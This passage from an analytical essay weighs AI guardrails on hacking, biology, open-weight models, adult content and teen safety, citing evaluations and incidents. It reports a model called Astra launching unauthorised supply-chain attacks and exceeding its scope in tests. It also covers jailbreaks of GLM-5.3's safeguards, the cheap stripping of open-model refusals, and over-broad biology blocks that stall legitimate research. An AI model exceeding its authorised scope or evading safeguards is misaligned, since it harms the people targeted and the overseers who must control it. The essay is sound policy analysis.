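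The improvement is large, but other testers got worse results. In September, AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also describes independent tests in which Astra exceeded its scope. These findings and OpenAI's can both be true, because OpenAI's test closely resembled an accident that the company had spent weeks studying, and Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of behaviour without learning to avoid others. The 0% is therefore good evidence about that situation, but much weaker evidence about the many others that a million users would create.

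These accidents add another term to the harm side:

tasks run by honest users × chance of an unauthorised attack × damage per attack

If 1 million new users each ran ten long security tasks a year, and one task in 100,000 ended in an unauthorised break-in, there would be 100 break-ins a year. At $100,000 each, they would cost $10 million. This figure does not depend on the share of users who are malicious, so even perfect vetting would reduce it only by limiting the number of users.

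A company could open the hacking abilities and still monitor for actions the user did not request, as OpenAI does with Astra. That would be far safer than switching off every check, especially since OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the July incident. But monitoring is harder when the user has asked for an attack, because permitted steps can look the same as forbidden ones.

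## What would change if the biology abilities were open to everyone?

If companies opened the biology abilities to everyone, the worst outcome would be far worse than with hacking and much harder to undo. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but a vaccine takes months or years to develop, test and manufacture, and a contagious disease can keep spreading in the meantime.

Most security teams have some use for a working exploit, but very few scientists need help with the most dangerous pathogen research, and those who do mostly work in specialised laboratories that an AI company can check. Far more people need help with ordinary medical work that looks dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. It also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic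 parts of snake venom. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens and toxins will block some of this work too.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology, and then less of it

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. When it launched the model in June, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. A skilled group can make a dangerous project look like ordinary research, so a short list of forbidden questions may not catch it.

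Anthropic illustrated the new abilities with a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to deliver genes. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Dyno Therapeutics had developed the candidates but not published them, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

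Anthropic worries that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The test only partly supports this worry, because Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and predicting one trait on a computer is far from making a virus that spreads.

The launch version of Anthropic's biology classifier had a wide safety margin, meaning that it blocked many requests that were almost certainly harmless. In August, Anthropic narrowed that margin. It rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. That figure counts blocks, so it doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic reports only that it checked that the classifier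 still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

Patients, students and doctors gained the most from this change. Scientists gained much less because, according to Anthropic's help page, Fable still diverts a large share of questions about virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design.

### What two studies of novices found

An attacker with a good design would still have to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners with this work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety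 classifiers, so the first group had roughly what the public would get if companies switched the classifiers off.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building an adeno-associated virus, the kind used in gene therapy, from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models seemed to help more with growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though that difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

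Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the success rate or lowered it by about a quarter.

The main result is weak evidence that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is better evidence against a very large effect. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

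*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study done entirely on computers, found a much larger effect. It gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets where the two groups could be compared, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

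The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Much of the gain therefore came from knowledge already in the models, which the novices sometimes failed to use well. Guardrails didn't hinder them much, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information. That finding applies to the guardrails of 2025, which were much looser than Fable's are now.

The two results are compatible, because answering a hard question about cells requires different skills from keeping cells alive. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. For one task, the models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner would have struggled to spot the mistakes.

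### How far today's models have moved on

Both studies used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which are several releases behind today's. Anthropic says Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that its assessments show the model could significantly help a malicious actor.

Current models are clearly strong at protein design. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, before its release in September, designed 12 molecules to attach to a target protein. Half were hits, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. Twelve is a small sample, but a method with a true hit rate of 15% would produce six or more hits less than 1% of the time.

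On a protein-design test that Anthropic reports for its current models, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Opus 5.5, which the public can use, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Restricting Mythos therefore does little to limit access to this ability unless Anthropic also keeps guardrails on Opus.

A repeat of the laboratory trial with these models would probably find a larger effect. Better models should make fewer of the DNA sequence mistakes that held back the novices in 2025, but they would do less for someone who keeps contaminating their samples. The fourfold gain on computer problems and the trial's upper limit of about 2.6 are therefore both poor forecasts of what would happen in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

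Automation could also reduce the need for people with laboratory skills. Deutscher reports that Anthropic has opened a laboratory near San Francisco where robots powered by Claude will do some of the work. Anthropic has also developed a protocol that lets Claude control laboratory equipment, find errors in experiments and fix them. An amateur would have trouble getting access to such a laboratory, but a well-funded group could build one.

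Trials with novices provide little information about skilled users, who know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic reports that its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. This is a company's estimate of its own staff's work, so it is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Still, experts could plausibly gain a lot even if novices gain little.

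Skilled users are also the ones Anthropic has reason to worry about. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases from the company's September threat report in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. "Could have supported" is a low bar, and it doesn't show what the scientists intended. Anthropic blocked the chats voluntarily, and Gounder argues that the cases expose gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research. Screening and federal rules would have to do more if companies dropped their guardrails.

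Outsiders have trouble checking how dangerous the models are. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological risk, objects that the company disclosed no independent assessment of that risk, although it gave outside reviewers a near-final model to assess some other dangers. The review also objects that Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence. If these objections are right, Anthropic could have misjudged the risk, and its biology blocks could be too strict or too loose.

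### Vetted access for biologists

Anthropic has exempted some customers from its biology classifiers. In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic said it vetted these customers by hand, checking whether their organisations were legitimate, whether they followed its policies and how well they protected information.

Most biologists had to wait for access to the Mythos-class models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists could spend them only on Opus-class models. Anthropic was still working with the US government to set up wider access. Vetted life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2.

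OpenAI offers biologists separate access to its general models and to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model it introduced in April and describes in *Rosalind*. To get this access to the general models, an organisation has to explain who it is and what it plans to do, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Selected developers and governments can also get GPT-Rosalind at OpenAI's expense for work such as early-warning systems and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*.

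| Programme | Who can get access | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists and their organisations | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology guardrails |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's general models for legitimate biology |
| GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations doing specialised research | A model built for life sciences |
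| Rosalind Biodefense | Selected developers and government partners | GPT-Rosalind at OpenAI's expense |

Anthropic gives approved biologists its strongest general model with looser guardrails. OpenAI may require biologists to get one approval for its general models and another for the model that is best at biology.

The biodefence programme follows the same principle as giving hacking tools to defenders first. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that frontier AI should give an advantage to the people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. A head start is probably worth more in biology than in hacking, because diagnostic tests and vaccines take so long to develop.

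Vetting should also be easier in biology. A laboratory has premises, equipment and safety procedures that a company can ask about, while a hacker may have only a laptop. For its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI considers biosafety and security controls and accepts only selected institutions that have service agreements with it. These conditions favour large institutions over small laboratories, whose scientists may be just as trustworthy. They would also do little to stop a government that ran a weapons programme inside a respectable institute. In their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, US intelligence agencies judge that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

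### What broad blocks cost research

*Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, published by pharmaphorum, reported that AI researchers criticised Anthropic soon after Fable's June launch, when they learned that the model would send biology and chemistry research questions to an older one. Anthropic has acknowledged that its blocks are frustrating for legitimate users, and OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

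Anthropic's own research strengthens the objection. *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results that the company obtained with a combination of Mythos and Opus models, while it blocked customers from using its most capable model for life-science research. In June, nine of the 14 protein targets in an earlier Anthropic study had yielded strong candidates for drug design. An outside laboratory with an equally good idea had to use a weaker model, so patients may wait longer for a treatment.

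Anthropic replies that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that skilled attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It also points out that many of the delays in drug development come from policy and operations, which a better model cannot fix. Suppose an early design stage takes six months of a ten-year project. Doing it ten times faster would save 5.4 months, or about 4.5% of the total. That is a real benefit, especially across many drugs, but much smaller than "ten times faster" suggests. Scientists who use Opus already get some of this benefit.

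The possible harm is much harder to estimate. Suppose that one of 1 million new users would try to start an epidemic, that success would cause $10 trillion of damage, and that the model would make success 1.4 times as likely. Access would then add $400 million of expected harm if that person's chance of success without the model were 1 in 10,000, and $40 billion if it were 1 in 100. The 1.4 comes from separate laboratory tasks and could be far off for a whole attack, and the other numbers are invented. Nobody knows the chance of success without the model well enough to choose between the two estimates.

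This uncertainty is a strong reason to keep the most dangerous help restricted. Opening it to everyone would benefit few legitimate scientists, because most of those who need it work in places that a company can vet. The case for opening drug design and toxicology is much stronger, since many more people need them and delays can hurt patients. A company could start by giving access to individual scientists whose identity it has verified, without requiring a contract with their employer. Molecular design is the hard part, because a model that is good at designing medicines may also be good at designing toxins, and a classifier can check only the request.

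## Do these guardrails matter if open models can be stripped of theirs?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. Only one person has to do it, because they can share the result. The developer's other guardrails don't apply to the retrained model.

If an open model stripped of its guardrails can write exploits, the guardrails on Claude and ChatGPT seem pointless. They wouldn't stop a determined criminal, who will use the open model instead, but they would still burden honest people every day. A security engineer who wants the better closed model has to put up with refusals, diverted requests and identity checks.

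Criminals might even prefer a somewhat worse open model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries more about a model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026 than about Anthropic's restricted one. Saxe describes attackers supervising teams of hacking agents that break into a network, stay there and spread. No AI company would see any of this if the attackers ran the model on private machines.

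Some open models barely need retraining to help with hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose but none of ten exploit-building tasks.

Baptista and Chen reported in August that Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training carries over when someone downloads the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but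 CAISI's result for the earlier model is consistent with theirs.

The objection is therefore right that people can remove the guardrails from open models. Whether this makes guardrails on closed models pointless depends on how capable the open models are.

### The gap between open and closed models

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by taking the best open model and finding when closed models were last at its level. Epoch AI did this for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and found an average gap of four months. It counted an open model as matching a closed one if the closed one was not significantly better. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

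*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure from a different index. On December 3, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this measure, the gap would be the same if American companies had never published any weights.

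These overall figures probably understate the gap. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. It also warns that companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

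CAISI's results show the same pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On CAISI's private programming test, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%.

By most estimates, leading open models are four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The gap was larger on the networks, but AISI treats that as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

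In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch's hacking index to place GLM-5.3 in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then tested the newest open model on three networks with stronger security and concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held since July.

| Measure | Open model | Closed model or level it matched | Gap |
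|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Overall, Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Hacking, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking, short tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Hacking, simulated networks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking, index, Barry | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models at the time | 6 to 7 months |
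| Hacking, newer networks, AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 5 months |

Models released a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about ten weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards a full exploit, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% and GLM-5.2 at 21.4%.

GLM-5.2's skill in biology is much harder to judge. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested. But the test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it measures the model's guardrails and is weak evidence of its skill. CAISI's report does not estimate the gap in months between GLM-5.2 and the American models in biology.

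The closest evidence is a set of olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, Opus 4.8 79.5% and Mythos Preview 83.0%, and the difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Open models may therefore already have much of the relevant scientific knowledge. But short exam questions are a poor test of the ability to design a virus or keep cells alive, so the five-month gap in hacking may not apply to biology.

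### What a few months are worth

Guardrails on closed models can keep an ability from criminals only until an open model catches up. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues argue that GLM-5.3 is similarly good at building complete exploits on its own. They report that in the meantime, trusted defenders had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

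Anthropic has an interest in this account, which makes its restriction look wise and a free competitor look dangerous. The account may also overstate GLM-5.3's abilities. Epoch's estimate suggests a lag of six or seven months, which, counted back from August, gives a date before Mythos Preview existed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, though that was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. For the hardest attacks, the delay was probably longer than five months.

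Open models also fall behind again with each new closed model. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 in November, but neither could complete Zero Energy, the network AISI had just called its hardest. By then, OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which both broke into it. As long as the gap lasts, guardrails keep attackers who depend on open models about five months behind. This delay matters a lot only when models are improving quickly.

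The delay before open models catch up is also more useful if defenders can finish their fixes in that time. Suppose a new model finds a batch of flaws, and vetted defenders need four months to get them fixed. If criminals get an equally good open model after five months, the fixes are already in place, but if they get one after three, they have a month to use the flaws. A small change in the delay, or in how fast people patch, can therefore decide whether a restriction keeps criminals from using those flaws.

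Even Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, while selected security partners used it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is long enough to warn people about a serious flaw, but rarely long enough to fix much.

The security fixes that defenders publish can also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model used the fixes to identify the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Once a user loaded a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. An open model that couldn't have found these flaws itself may still be able to exploit them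 once a better model has helped someone write the fix.

The cost of running an open model offers little protection. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which few people own but anyone can rent. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long attempt on one of its networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, cost $1.19, though it didn't get as far. Hardware requirements also fall over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

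### What happened after GLM-5.3

In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of harm. "Black October" followed, with a run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software and more reported hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it. He expects an expensive, forced change in how people work with software, and he now doubts that "fine" is the right word for that.

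Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox attack would need a malicious website and people to visit it. Someone who discloses a flaw may also be helping to get it fixed, not attacking anyone. Black October is therefore better evidence that AI can find flaws than that criminals are exploiting them.

The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the British NCSC has seen since September is more relevant. The NCSC attributes it partly to cheap open models and illegal resellers. This supports the objection, because some criminals evidently don't need permission from the companies that make closed models.

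But the same evidence also suggests that guardrails had been preventing some attacks. The rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release. If better open models contributed to it, the models available earlier had limited some attackers. The timing can't prove this, because other models and attack tools were also improving. The resellers of illegal access to closed models are better evidence, because few criminals would bother with them if open models were just as useful.

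The objection is strongest against guardrails on abilities that open models already have. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 on AISI's newer networks, so a criminal who downloads Kimi probably gets more help than our security engineer, who is diverted from Fable to the much weaker Opus 4.8. Blocking that level of help may still deter people who wouldn't bother to run their own model, but it will rarely stop a professional criminal.

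In biology, a delay can reduce expected harm even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an openly available model would add a 1% chance per year of an epidemic costing $10 trillion. Keeping that ability out of reach for five more months would avoid about $42 billion of expected harm. The delay would avoid almost nothing if an open model could already give the same help, so the lack of a measurement of the biology gap matters a great deal.

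### Can protection survive release?

Developers of open models cannot rely on classifiers or bans, so researchers have looked for protection that stays in the weights. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less for hostile retraining to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them.

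The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. Earlier protections, added after the main training, typically failed within a few dozen steps.

This was a real improvement, but the models were tiny by the standards of 2026. They could also still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A model that reasons well and can search the web may need to remember very little. "Unlearning" tries to remove knowledge after training, but according to the Frontier Model Forum's report on mitigations, an attacker may be able to restore that knowledge with a small dataset, or the model may work it out again from related facts.

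Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking. Writing good software requires understanding how it fails, and much of a model's skill comes from practice on tasks. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. A developer who wants a strong coding model has little reason to filter out material that helps it code.

Another approach is to attack the model before release and see how dangerous it becomes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking, using practice challenges. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High threshold in both fields. It might have let people do slightly more in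 biology than other open models did. OpenAI cited these results in its decision to publish the weights.

This is a much better test than asking whether the original model refuses, because it measures what a determined attacker would end up with. But it doesn't protect anyone after release, and a reassuring result can soon be out of date. On Epoch's general index, the largest gpt-oss model scored 140.8 and o3 scored 147.3, but by April 2026 another open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. The uncertainty ranges for Kimi and o3 overlap, and the index doesn't measure biology or hacking separately, but within nine months it was no longer safe to assume that open models were weaker than o3.

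Comparing a new model with existing open ones has another weakness. If each developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass the test while the total danger keeps rising. OpenAI's comparison with a fixed threshold avoids this problem, provided a company is willing to withhold the weights of any model that crosses the threshold.

Nothing requires other developers to run such a test. CAISI didn't strip GLM-5.2's refusals in its own evaluation, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. In July, AISI judged that no current approach guarantees the safety of an open model, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

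### Resilience, and the time it takes

If guardrails only delay misuse and open models can't be made safe, society has to be able to withstand some misuse. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Such defences, which include patching software and screening DNA orders, work just as well against someone who has downloaded an open model such as Kimi.

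Supporters of open models argue that openness helps build this resilience. Z.ai says that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control those tools. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

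Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, calls this overstated in the same article. He says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, and concludes that the industry shouldn't publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities. So someone can accept all the objection's claims about stripped models and conclude that open releases need more limits, rather than that closed models need fewer.

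Papadatos is probably right about the hospital. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Resilience mostly requires this kind of organisational change, so it will be slow too, while criminals can adapt faster because they have far fewer people to consult.

Restrictions can give defenders some of the time they need. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Five months is enough to fix many flaws in a browser, but not to replace a hospital's old computers or to develop and manufacture most vaccines, so those longer projects need to start long before a particular model appears. Anthropic's attempts to block distillation may also lengthen the gap slightly, if open developers have been training their models on Claude's answers.

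Restrictions on models rarely interfere with efforts to build resilience. A classifier at OpenAI, for example, doesn't stop a hospital from buying new equipment. The two conflict when a guardrail keeps defenders from using the best models, though vetting defenders faster would reduce that problem.

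## What happened when limits on conversation and images were loosened?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given everyone access to its models' strongest hacking or biology abilities, so predictions about what would happen if they did are based on tests and guesswork. Companies have been more willing to loosen limits on conversation and images. OpenAI planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, then dropped the idea. xAI let people on X, its social network, use Grok to edit photographs of strangers, and users made millions of sexualised images in under two weeks.

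### OpenAI's plan for an adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT. TechSpot reports that he promised erotica for verified adults and denied that ChatGPT would become a porn generator. His stated aim was to "treat adult users like adults," according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this work cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%, which left at least a fifth of them.

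Advisers, employees and investors objected to adult mode. They feared people would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot, and one adviser warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach," according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026). They also worried about children. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a risk that faulty age checks would let millions of minors reach explicit content.

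The launch of ChatGPT's adult mode slipped from December 2025 to early 2026. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI shelved the mode indefinitely in late March. OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). It also had commercial reasons, as it was concentrating on its core products and had closed its video app, Sora, that same week. The decision is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous adult mode would have been, and there are no results to examine because OpenAI never released it.

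In September, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still applied its usual limits to requests for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article.

In October OpenAI announced stricter rules on mass attacks. ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past attacks and the people who carried them out, even where the same detail is available elsewhere online, and would not reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking." A historian of terrorism therefore cannot apply for more detail through an equivalent of Daybreak.

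A rule against repeating facts that a search engine would find does very little to reduce uplift. It makes more sense as a way to avoid reinforcing someone's fixation on violence. OpenAI is also letting ChatGPT end conversations that show signs of such a fixation, and may pause the user's account if this happens several times.

### How ChatGPT decides who is an adult

An adult mode needs some way to keep children out. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI says the signals it uses include the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use. Anyone the model estimates to be under 18, or who gives an age between 13 and 17, automatically gets a version with stronger protections. OpenAI launched that version in August and describes it in *Introducing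 ChatGPT for Teens*.

None of these signals proves a user's age. A 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may keep the same hours and ask for help with the same essays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and 100 million under 18, and that the model misclassifies 2% of the adults and 5% of the minors. It would put 18 million adults in the teenage version and 5 million minors in the adult one. Moving the cut-off would reduce one kind of error and increase the other, as with any classifier. But minors, unlike attackers, are a large group, so an age model can make millions of mistakes in both directions.

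Adults have a reason to report their own cases, and some complained after the rollout, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely*. They can prove their age to Persona, a verification company, with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate.

A 15-year-old whom the model classifies as an adult has no reason to complain. OpenAI now keeps checking new signals after its first estimate, which should catch some of these users. Requiring ID from everyone who wanted erotica would catch more, but many adults would hesitate to hand over a passport for that, even if the company promised to delete it.

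### Does the teenage version work?

Estimating a user's age correctly helps only if the protections for teenagers work. In October the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, had tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teenage version came out. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but no alerts reached parents when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent.

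Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that a tester in the same tests posed as a 13-year-old and talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. Conversations of up to an hour didn't trigger one either. New accounts give a monitoring system little history to draw on, which may explain some of the failures, but most parents would expect an alert when a child plainly says she means to end her life.

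These results suggest that refusing a type of content is easier than recognising a person in danger. That is mildly encouraging for efforts to keep erotica from known minors, but it adds to the worry that OpenAI's adviser raised.

The day after the institute published its rating, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT's free users a new model, GPT-6 Luna. Luna did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, on the company's own tests for users under 18, which are part of the system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Luna scored 0.734 on emotional reliance, down from 0.927 for the older model. This score roughly measures whether a model avoids making teenagers depend on it. On sexual content, the reported scores were 0.904 for the new model and 0.984 for the old one.

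If the scores are shares of acceptable answers, the drop from 0.984 to 0.904 means the unacceptable share rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%, and on emotional reliance it rose from 7.3% to 26.6%. These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the test questions are not a sample of what teenagers really ask.

The new models also refuse less often, which may explain some of the decline. But refusing less doesn't have to lead to a decline, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the larger model, applies limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Luna may also have improved since. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a further update to its system card, dated October 29.

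### The images people made with Grok

In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok's public account to alter photos of real women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or changing their poses. Grok posted the results publicly. xAI had recently added an editing feature that needed only a short instruction such as "put her in a bikini," according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

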